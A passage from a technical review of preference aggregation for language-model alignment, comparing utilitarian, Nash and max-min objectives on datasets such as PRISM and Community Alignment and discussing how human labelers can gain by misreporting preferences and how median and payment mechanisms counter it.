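Most of these experiments use two to five rewards for attributes such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, not the reward functions of different people. The results carry over most directly if people differ only in how much they value a few attributes. Suppose person i's reward is R_i = Σ_k a_ik·r_k, where r_k scores attribute k and a_ik is how much the person cares about it. Then

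Σ_i w_i·R_i = Σ_k ( Σ_i w_i·a_ik ) · r_k

If 500 people's rewards are each a weighted sum of the same three attribute rewards, any weighted sum of the people's rewards is also a weighted sum of those three. The developer can therefore map the trade-offs between the attributes once, calculate each person's return from every policy on the map, and apply any welfare objective without further training. Zhong and colleagues' low-dimensional reward model has the same form.

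However, some of the combined weights may be negative. If most people want casual answers, the best policy lies outside a map that only rewards formality. The developer then needs another model trained to be casual. A map of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour also won't help with disagreements about politics, which depend on other features of a response.

Without shared attributes, most of the methods become impractical. With 100 separate rewards, a grid of weights in steps of 0.1 has about 43 trillion points. Rewarded soups would need only 100 training runs, but multi-objective decoding would have to run 100 models for every token. The failure prefix in PRISM also becomes harder to interpret, since almost any response will score badly on someone's reward function.

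The Pareto front also becomes less informative as the number of people grows. If ten people's preferences between two policies are independent and evenly split, the chance that all ten agree is 0.2 percent. With 100 people, it is about 1 in 10³⁰, so almost every policy is Pareto optimal. *GraphAllocBench* notes that hypervolume takes a lot of computation when there are many objectives.

A more practical way to map the trade-offs for a large population would be to vary a single parameter, such as α in the isoelastic family, to move from the utilitarian policy towards max-min. Five values of α give five policies to compare, however many people there are. Training each policy still requires everyone's rewards, but Ghari and colleagues describe a way to reduce the work for a fixed set of weights by training on a random sample of the rewards between merges. In their error bound, the term due to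 sampling shrinks as the sample grows and hardly depends on the total number of rewards. The proof assumes convex losses, and their experiments used only three rewards.

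## What happens when the objectives are compared on data from diverse people?

Few researchers have compared the utilitarian, Nash and max-min objectives on real people's judgements, and those who have mostly found small differences. No published experiment appears to have trained one language model under each of the three objectives and then asked the people behind the reward functions to rate the results. The existing comparisons differ in whose preferences they use and who scores the outcome, which affects how strong their evidence is.

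### Data sets that record who made each judgement

Many preference data sets don't record who made each comparison. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give the widely used HH data set as an example, with 169,352 comparisons by 115 people. They built the Community Alignment data set to fill this gap. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) introduced an earlier one, PRISM, in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*.

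| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | People born in 75 countries | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Language | English | 66% of comparisons not in English |
| Judgement | Rating of each response from 1 to 100 | Choice of the best of four responses |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts judged by at least ten people | None | 2,582 |

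PRISM participants filled in a survey about themselves and then talked to language models on subjects they chose, though the researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial topics. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider. Unlike a simple choice, the ratings show how strongly a person prefers one answer to another. Kirk and colleagues caution that ratings are harder to compare between people, since one person's 70 may be another's 85.

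In Community Alignment, many people judged the same responses to the same prompts, so researchers can observe disagreement directly. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts and rarely rated the same answers. DICES, a 2023 data set by Aroyo and colleagues, also has several raters for each conversation and records their demographics, but the raters judged only whether the conversations were safe.

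Opinion surveys are another source of data. GlobalOpinionQA has 2,554 multiple-choice questions and gives the share of each country's respondents who chose each answer. Researchers can use these shares to estimate a reward function for a country, but not for an individual.

### How many judgements does one person's reward function need?

Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a separate linear reward to each person in four data sets and tested how well these rewards predicted held-out choices.

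| Choices about | Comparisons per person | Features | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 480 | 5 | 87.8% |
| Food donations | 45 | 7 | 79.5% |
| Language model responses (Community Alignment) | 57 | 15 | 74.5% |
| Self-driving car dilemmas | 69 | 20 | 60.1% |

Accuracy was lower where people had supplied fewer comparisons per feature, although the questions also differed in difficulty. For the car dilemmas, the fitted rewards were so overconfident that their log loss was 1.0, worse than the 0.69 that results from giving every option a probability of 50 percent.

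The Community Alignment rewards are accurate enough to be useful, but they are noisy. The researchers split each person's comparisons into two halves and used each half to estimate how including one person in the training data changes another's welfare. The two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.39, compared with 0.90 for the kidney data. A typical PRISM participant supplied about a third as many comparisons as the people in this test, so fitting an individual reward to PRISM would require using very few features or using other people's data as well.

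### Comparisons with real raters

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test, which is also one of the oldest, in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They asked small groups of people in the UK to write their opinions on political questions. A version of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, then wrote 16 candidate consensus statements for each group. A reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each statement, and the researchers chose the statement that scored highest on a welfare objective from the isoelastic family. The members then rated the chosen statements on a seven-point scale.

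The researchers compared statements picked by the utilitarian, Nash and max-min objectives, and scored them by all three measures of welfare. No objective did reliably better on its own measure. The 95 percent confidence interval excluded chance in only one comparison, where, contrary to expectation, the utilitarian statement earned a higher minimum agreement than the max-min one. If the nine comparisons (three pairs of objectives on three measures) were independent, at least one interval would exclude chance 37 percent of the time even with no real differences between the objectives.

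Bakker and colleagues suggest that the utilitarian objective already raised the agreement of the strongest dissenters, leaving little for the other objectives to add. Selecting statements with the reward model also had only a modest effect. On questions that divided the group, the statement selected under the utilitarian objective won everyone's agreement 40.8 percent of the time (95 percent interval 35.4 to 46.2), compared with 31.9 percent (26.8 to 36.9) for a single statement with no selection. Since selection gained only about nine points, the difference between two ways of selecting is probably smaller. Each group also received its own statement, so the experiment didn't test one policy that has to serve everybody.

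Wojtowicz and colleagues considered one policy for everybody, using the fitted rewards of 2,387 people in Community Alignment. The utilitarian policy left some people worse off than random choice would, so they also maximised total welfare while keeping everyone's welfare above a floor. As they raised the floor towards zero, the score for random choice, the worst outcomes disappeared but average welfare fell. Most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people, which meant moving the policy away from what nearly everyone else wanted.

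Setting the floor as high as possible would give the max-min objective, but with this many people it could achieve very little. If two people have exactly opposite preferences, one loses whatever the other gains over random choice. The highest possible minimum gain is then zero, which random choice already achieves.

In the same calculations, random dictatorship achieved less than the maximum total welfare, by 26 percent in Community Alignment, 16 percent in the kidney data, 31 percent in the food data and 42 percent in the car data. The loss was greater where majorities were narrower. When people's choices were nearly consistent, random dictatorship distributed welfare more evenly than the other rules compared. These results come from real preferences, but the researchers calculated the policies directly from the fitted rewards. They didn't train a language model or test the Nash objective,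 and nobody rated the resulting answers.

The coffee experiment by Brodkey and colleagues, described earlier, also used real preferences but let the policy differ between groups.

### Comparisons on opinion surveys

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki have trained language models on survey data under several objectives. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), they gave Gemma-2B-it survey questions and asked it to rank the possible answers as a typical group would. The prompt did not name a country, so a single response had to serve every country. The model's score for a country was 1 if it ranked the answers exactly as that country's respondents did, and lower the more positions it got wrong.

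| Reward used in training | Average score | Worst-served country's score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over countries | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Lowest of any country | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Highest of any country | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive weights | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Of the four objectives, training on the lowest reward produced the lowest score for the worst-served country, and training on the mean produced the highest. (The paper's discussion says adaptive weights gave a worst-country score of 0.61, but the table lists that figure as the average.) The paper gives no confidence intervals, so differences of 0.01 to 0.03 could easily be noise. Still, the table doesn't support the idea that training on the lowest reward protects the worst-off.

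On a second task, the model had to predict the share of people choosing each answer. When the researchers trained it to reduce the distance between the predicted and actual shares, the mean, the minimum and the adaptive weights all produced an average distance of 0.05 and a worst-country distance of 0.06. The adaptive method probably matched the mean because it was just averaging. It switches to the plain mean whenever a fairness index is at least 0.9, which happens when the standard deviation of the countries' rewards is less than about a third of their mean. The index for this measure was already 0.98 before preference training began.

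In their 2026 follow-up, Srewa and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.99 to keep the adaptive weights active for most of training. The 28 percent improvement over averaging mentioned earlier is their largest across several models, tasks and measures, so a typical gain would be smaller.

Both experiments used a model's predictions of real people's survey answers for training and scoring, so no real people judged the trained model.

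In the five-country experiment described earlier, Ramesh and colleagues averaged the gains for the worst-served country over five random seeds. However, the experiment left out disagreement within countries, because each training pair set a country's most common answer against a randomly chosen alternative. If a country split 51 to 49 between two answers, the data recorded only that it preferred the first.

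### Raters played by a language model

Max-min looks best in experiments with simulated raters, such as the MaxMin-RLHF tests described earlier, where GPT-4 played the users. Such experiments can show that an algorithm works as intended when groups are distinct, but not how often real groups are that distinct.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that a model prompted with a demographic label may rely on stereotypes and exaggerate differences that real respondents don't show. This would favour max-min by making the groups more different from each other and the people within each group more alike. Of the 70 works in their survey, only 29 stated both a goal for handling disagreement and a measured human population to test it against.

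### Do demographic groups capture the disagreement?

Max-min over demographic groups protects a minority only if its members belong to the same group. Suppose a population has equal numbers of women and men, 85 percent of women and 75 percent of men prefer answer X to answer Y, and everyone values their preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0. Always answering X gives women an average return of 0.85 and men 0.75, the best possible result for both groups. Max-min over gender therefore selects this policy, as does the utilitarian objective, and the 20 percent of people who prefer Y get nothing. If we instead group people by the answer they prefer, max-min selects X and Y with equal probability.

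Gender explains only 1.6 percent of the variation in preferences here. More generally, when there are two answers and everyone's preferences are equally strong, max-min over demographic groups can differ from the utilitarian objective only if the majorities in different groups prefer different answers.

None of these studies reports what share of real disagreement demographic labels explain, although the case for using such groups depends on it. Indirect evidence suggests that individuals differ greatly. Before building their data set, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries. Each person saw 20 prompts and chose among answers that expressed different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but in every country a substantial share leaned clearly towards each combination of values. A max-min objective over the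 five countries would compare five averages and miss most of this variation within countries.

The PRISM results are similar. Kirk and colleagues tested whether age, gender, ethnicity, religion and birthplace predicted which topics people raised. Only 11 percent of the estimated effects were significant at the 1 percent level, though this was more than the 1 percent expected by chance. People from different backgrounds often asked the same things. In one cluster of prompts asking whether God exists, seven participants were religious and seven were not. Across such clusters, people still preferred different answers.

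Demographic labels can still reveal harm that an average hides. Kirk and colleagues let random samples of 100 Americans choose which of the 21 models everyone would get, based on the sample's average ratings. When all 100 were white, the population as a whole tended to be happier with the choice than when the sample was representative, but non-white people were worse off. In a more extreme hypothetical example from Wu and Bodhwani, one group chooses option A 80 percent of the time, an equally large group chooses it 20 percent of the time, and a model predicts the reverse. The model matches the population's 50–50 split but is wrong about both groups. Wu and Bodhwani recommend using demographic attributes to define and audit a population, without assuming that everyone in a group shares one point of view.

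Finer groups capture more of the disagreement but leave fewer people in each. If we divide a sample of 300 people into four age bands, two genders and four ethnic groups, each of the 32 cells has about nine people. An estimate of the share who prefer one answer has a standard error of up to 17 percentage points in a cell that small. Treating every person as a separate group makes it even more likely that whoever appears worst off does so only by chance. If 2,387 people all had the same true return, the lowest estimate would be about 3.5 standard errors too low.

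Clusters inferred from people's choices, as in MaxMin-RLHF, match the purpose of max-min better than demographic groups do. But they are harder to explain to the public, and a developer can't check them against a census. A reasonable compromise would be to train on inferred clusters and report the results by demographic group as well.

### Why the objectives often look alike

When people mostly agree, every objective leads to nearly the same policy. About half of the questions in Bakker and colleagues' main evaluation didn't divide the group. Shared views also made the objectives produce nearly the same policy in the angular-mean experiments on the original data.

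Disagreement can also stay hidden because the candidate responses are too similar. Zhang and colleagues gave 21 language models everyday prompts and sampled four responses to each. On average, the set included a response expressing traditional values only 15 percent of the time. When they asked for four responses representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60 percent. They also trained models on PRISM's prompts, using GPT-4o to choose the preferred responses and judge the results. Models trained on PRISM's original responses barely learned to favour a given set of values, while those trained on the more diverse responses beat the models they were fine-tuned from about 70 to 90 percent of the time. If nobody compares a religious answer with a secular one, the reward models can't represent that disagreement, and the choice of objective can't affect how the policy resolves it.

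Picking from a small set of candidates has a similar effect. A statement that the model writes 1 percent of the time appears among 16 candidates only 15 percent of the time, so the best compromise is often missing from the set that a max-min objective is applied to.

Weak reward models shrink the differences further. If predicted and actual agreement are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, choosing the statement with the highest predicted agreement achieves only 30 percent of the gain that perfect predictions would. The gap between two objectives shrinks by roughly the same proportion.

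A strong KL penalty also narrows the gap, because it keeps every policy close to the reference policy. In the X-Y-Z example, with group 1 as 80 percent of the population and no penalty, the worst-off group gets 0 under the utilitarian objective and 0.54 under max-min. If the reference policy chooses the three actions equally often, the figures become 0.37 and 0.52 at β = 1, and 0.46 and 0.48 at β = 10. An experiment with a strong penalty could therefore show almost no difference between objectives whose results differ sharply without one. The penalty probably doesn't explain the 2025 results on survey data, where β was only 0.05 and the researchers rescaled the rewards to a standard size.

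Many of the tests are also too small to detect modest differences. An experiment needs about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true win rate of 55 percent, and about 4,900 for a win rate of 52 percent. A claim about the worst-off group needs that many comparisons from each group. In PRISM, model rankings from smaller samples were unstable. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants and ranked the 21 models by those participants' ratings, support was spread fairly evenly over the top ten.

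The same data give a reason to expect the choice of objective to matter in larger and better tests. When people in PRISM's US sample saw the most popular model alongside three others, it was their first choice only 45 percent of the time, so many people would have preferred something else to any single model.

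## Can people gain by misreporting what they want?

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can raise their own true return by misreporting their preferences, whatever other people report. If a rule lacks this property, a developer may end up maximising welfare for reward functions that nobody has.

### A lie for each objective

In the X-Y-Z example, group 1 is 80 percent of the population and group 2 is 20 percent. Their returns are (1, 0) from X, (0, 1) from Y and (0.7, 0.4) from Z. As in the earlier example of rescaled rewards, group 2 gains under the utilitarian objective if it exaggerates its rewards enough to switch the policy from X to Z. Under max-min, exaggerating backfires, and group 2 gains instead by understating its rewards so that it looks worse off.

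Rescaling everyone's returns to run from 0 to 1 stops both of these lies from working, but group 2 can still gain by understating how much it likes the compromise, Z. If it reports 0.31 for Z instead of 0.4, the max-min policy chooses Y more often and group 2's true return rises from 0.538 to 0.568. If it reports 0.2, the policy becomes a coin toss between X and Y, and group 2 gets only 0.5. Group 1 can gain in the same way by reporting 0.61 for Z instead of 0.7. But if both groups tell these lies, Z looks worse than the coin toss, and each gets 0.5 instead of the 0.538 it would have received if both had reported honestly.

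Using ranks doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. Under max-quantile, which maximises the lowest rank by volume, group 2 can raise its return from 0.474 to 0.491 by reporting 0.31 for Z. Under the Nash objective, it can raise its return from 0.267 to 0.347 by subtracting 0.1 from all its reported rewards.

A different lie works on pooled reward models, because they follow the Borda count. In the earlier example, 60 percent of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A, so B gets the highest reward. A's supporters can make A win if just over a third of them claim to prefer C, the clumsy version of B, to B itself. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with showing that annotators can have incentives to misreport.

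### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under nearly every voting rule. If a rule doesn't use chance, accepts any ranking of the options, and has at least three possible winners, it can be strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person's favourite always wins.

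Asking for reward functions instead of rankings doesn't avoid the theorem. Wojtowicz and colleagues explain that a strategyproof rule in effect gives each person a menu that depends only on other people's reports, then picks that person's favourite item. If the items are single options, the favourite depends only on how the person ranks them. The theorem therefore covers any rule that picks one of three or more responses to a prompt, if people can rank those responses in any order.

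The theorem doesn't cover every way of choosing a policy. Suppose a model faces many prompts, each with two possible responses, and gives whichever response the majority prefers. A person's return is an average over prompts, so they can't do better than vote honestly on each one. This makes the rule strategyproof, and it has no dictator. The theorem doesn't apply because, when returns add up across prompts, people can rank whole policies in only some of the possible orders. Wojtowicz and colleagues call such rules voting by issues and prove that they are strategyproof even when the vote on each prompt sets the probability of each response instead of picking one.

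### Rules that use chance

In 1977, Gibbard studied rules that take people's rankings and return a lottery over the options. Such a rule is strategyproof in Gibbard's sense if misreporting a ranking can never raise a person's expected utility, whatever utilities underlie their true ranking. Lederer (2025) explains in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* that, with three or more options, random dictatorship is the only rule that is strategyproof in this sense, treats all voters equally, and always chooses an option if everyone ranks it first.

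With a single state, policies are lotteries over actions, so Gibbard's theorem applies to any method that uses only rankings of the actions. It is less clear how far the theorem applies to methods that use rewards or combine many prompts. Voting by issues shows that random dictatorship is not the only strategyproof method. According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, nobody has an explicit description of every strategyproof rule for people who maximise expected utility, even for lotteries over a few options.

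Gibbard also assumed that nobody is indifferent between two options, which is unrealistic when some options are paraphrases of the same answer. Under random dictatorship, if the person drawn is indifferent, a second randomly drawn person can break the tie. That keeps the rule strategyproof, but some other lottery may be better for everyone. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, 2015) proves that no extension of random dictatorship avoids this inefficiency and remains strategyproof, even under a much weaker definition of strategyproofness.

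Lederer studies rules that only have to resist lies from people with certain utilities. One such rule chooses any option that a majority ranks first, and otherwise picks at random among the options that someone ranks first. With three options, it is strategyproof for people who prefer their first choice to their second at least as strongly as they prefer their second to their third. People who like their second choice almost as much as their first may still gain by lying.

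Lederer also proves that with four or more options, a rule that always chooses the majority winner can be manipulated for almost any class of utilities. This result applies to maximal lotteries, the solution that Nash learning from human feedback aims for when there is no KL penalty.

### Manipulating preference training

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to labelers who choose which reward function to express through their comparisons. It shows that labelers can manipulate both pessimistic welfare optimisation and MaxMin-RLHF.

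In the first example, a model gives one of two answers. Labeler 1 values answer a at ½ and answer b at ¾, while labeler 2 values a at ½ and b at 0. The utilitarian choice is a. If labeler 1 pretends a is worth 0, the choice becomes b. Labeler 1 gains ¼ and labeler 2 loses ½. Pessimism doesn't prevent this, because it guards against uncertain estimates, and the false reward can be estimated exactly.

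For max-min, suppose instead that labeler 2 values b at ⅜. If both labelers report honestly, max-min again chooses a, which gives each of them ½. If labeler 1 tells the same lie, a appears to give labeler 1 nothing, so b has the higher minimum. If the policy can mix the answers, it chooses b 57 percent of the time, and labeler 1 still gains.

A single labeler can do far more damage in the worst case. Suppose 100 people each value answer a at about 0.01, one person values answer b at 0.001, and the method accepts reported values up to 1. Answer b rhymes. Nobody cares about rhyme, but the one person claims to love it, which raises their reported value for b to almost 1 and just outweighs the other 100. The method chooses b, and total welfare falls from about 1 to 0.001. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar example to show that the pessimistic utilitarian policy can be almost arbitrarily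 bad. The example requires honest values to be tiny compared with the largest value the method accepts, and rescaling everyone's returns to the same range would defeat this particular lie.

Comparisons also limit how people can exaggerate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeler expresses a stronger preference by choosing the preferred response more consistently. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that choosing more consistently always helps a labeler under pooled training if the model chooses between two responses with the predicted probabilities. This is hardly dishonest, since a careful reader would do the same. If everyone already answers with perfect consistency, no one can exaggerate, and pooled training becomes strategyproof in this setting.

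### The median remedy and its cost

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose replacing the average reward function with a median. They estimate each labeler's weights on a set of features and take the median for each feature. They then choose the policy with the highest pessimistic estimate of return under these median weights.

Suppose five people give formality weights of −2, −1, 0.5, 1 and 3. The average is 0.3, so a utilitarian model writes formally. If the first person reports −100, the average becomes negative and the model writes casually. The median stays at 0.5 however far the first person exaggerates.

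This protection holds only if the policy can set the average amount of each feature independently, anywhere within its range. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum or minimum, depending on the sign of its median weight, so the method is in effect a majority vote on each feature. The assumption fails when features trade off against each other, as brevity and detail do. It also fails in the X-Y-Z example if the features are the three actions, because more of one means less of the others.

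If labelers could report their weights directly, honesty would be exactly optimal. Estimating the weights from comparisons introduces errors, so a labeler could gain an amount of order κ·√(d/n) by misreporting. Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeler, and κ measures how poorly those comparisons cover the possible policies.

For k labelers, Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the loss in average welfare by terms of order

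√(d/k) + C*·k·√(d/n)

where C* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. The √(d/k) term is the cost of using the median instead of the average. It should shrink as more people take part, but only if tastes are roughly symmetric. Like the sign estimator, the median goes wrong when a minority cares much more than the majority, however many people there are.

The other term grows with the number of labelers. With 1,000 labelers, 15 features and C* equal to 1, k·√(d/n) falls below 1 only after 15 million comparisons per person. The bound may be loose, but it guarantees little for data sets of realistic size.

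Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no strategyproof method can guarantee k people more than 1/k of the best total. Their proof combines the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem with an example in which one person is a dictator. The dictator's favourite is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, while their second choice is worth almost 1 to everybody, so the dictatorship achieves about 1/k of the best total. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the limit to random policies using a version of Gibbard's theorem for lotteries. That step is less secure, because Gibbard's theorem requires resistance to lies under every utility function that fits a ranking, while their construction uses only one for each ranking. Actual losses can be much smaller, as they were for random dictatorship in the four data sets described earlier.

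### Charging people for their influence

Payments can make honest reporting worthwhile without giving up the utilitarian policy. The standard method, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, charges each person for the loss their participation causes everyone else.

In the X-Y-Z example with 100 people, group 2's exaggeration changes the policy from X to Z. This lowers group 1's total return from 80 to 56, so group 2 pays the difference of 24. Its 20 members gain only 0.4 each, or 8 in total, so exaggerating leaves them worse off by 16 overall.

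Park and colleagues adapt this method to labelers who give each answer a probability instead of picking one. Suppose one labeler gives two answers 60 and 40 percent, and everyone else gives them 20 and 80. An aggregation rule takes the lowest probability anyone gave each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives 33 and 67 percent. If the first labeler instead claims 87 and 13 percent, the result is about 60 and 40, which is what they wanted.

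To prevent such lies, Park and colleagues choose the aggregate opinion that minimises the total distance from everyone's reported opinions. Labeler i then pays

c_i = Σ_{j≠i} d(P_j, aggregate) − min_p Σ_{j≠i} d(P_j, p)

where P_j is labeler j's reported opinion and d is a measure of distance. The charge is the extra distance between the aggregate and the other labelers' opinions that results from including labeler i. After paying it, labeler i does best when the total distance from their own true opinion and everyone else's reports is as small as possible. The rule minimises exactly that total if labeler i reports honestly.

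The guarantee assumes that labelers care only about how close the aggregate is to their own opinion and how much they pay. It also assumes that they measure closeness by the developer's formula and all trade it against money at the same known rate. A labeler may instead care about the trained model's behaviour, or care more about one dangerous answer than about overall closeness. If a unit of money matters less to richer people, the charges will also deter them less. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges as taxes, or that companies could adjust labelers' pay, but their experiments did not test the payments.

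Payments seem more natural when organisations share the cost of training a model. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups, such as hospitals or company departments, that each report a reward model and their number of members. Without payments, groups can usually gain by lying under the utilitarian objective with a KL penalty, even if every reward model has the same maximum. For example, a group can understate the value of its least favourite response. A VCG-style payment that includes the KL penalty makes honesty optimal and leaves no honest group worse off for taking part. But this payment rule requires welfare to be a sum, so it doesn't work for the Nash or max-min objective.

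To calculate each group's payment exactly, the developer has to train another model without that group's rewards, so ten groups require ten extra training runs. The developer can approximate the payments by stopping those runs early or reusing saved versions of the main model.

Sun and colleagues tested the payments on versions of Llama-2 7B, with one group that valued harmlessness and another that valued humour. Without payments, a group gained by overstating its size or by subtracting some of the other group's reward from its own. Honest reporting was the best choice in every case once payments were added. The theory guarantees this result when the developer picks the best of a fixed set of models, as in this test, so the test doesn't show how real organisations would behave.

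*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) takes another approach, adjusting each worker's weight over time so that honest workers gain more long-term influence or payment. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe earlier work of this kind as identifying the most accurate labeler. That goal makes sense when questions have right answers, but accuracy is hard to define when people want different things.

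### Single raters and organised groups

One labeler among thousands has little to gain by misreporting. In the setting that Wojtowicz and colleagues study, a labeler who supplies a thousandth of the data can gain at most a thousandth of the benefit that their ideal model would give them over random choice. But some labeler pools are small. InstructGPT had roughly 40 contractors, who each supplied 2.5 percent of the data on average, and one contractor could have supplied a much larger share of the comparisons on a rare topic.

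Coordinated groups have more power. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) studies a broad class of voting rules with n voters. Under certain conditions on how votes are distributed, a group much smaller than √n can almost never change the result to its advantage, and a much larger one almost always can. The threshold is around √n because chance alone produces margins of about that many votes in a balanced contest. With a million voters, √n is 1,000, or 0.1 percent of them. Changing the result of a lopsided contest takes far more people, like the 20 percent of the population needed to make A win in the Borda example.

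Leaderboards provide some evidence of how many votes manipulation requires. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated attacks on a dataset of about 1.7 million real votes and found that adding hundreds of new votes could improve a model's rank. Chatbot Arena's ranking is fitted in the same kind of way as a reward model, but moving up a ranking may be easier than changing how a trained model behaves.

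Max-min may be especially vulnerable to organised groups because it ignores group size. If a developer infers groups from people's choices, a few dozen people who coordinate their answers could form a separate cluster and make it look worse off than all the others. Payments don't prevent coordinated lying either. If two people tell the same lie and either lie alone would have changed the policy, neither pays anything under VCG, because removing one of them leaves the policy the same.

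Inconsistent answers can also distort the data, even when nobody is lying. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. This filter would probably miss people who exaggerate, because their answers are unusually consistent.
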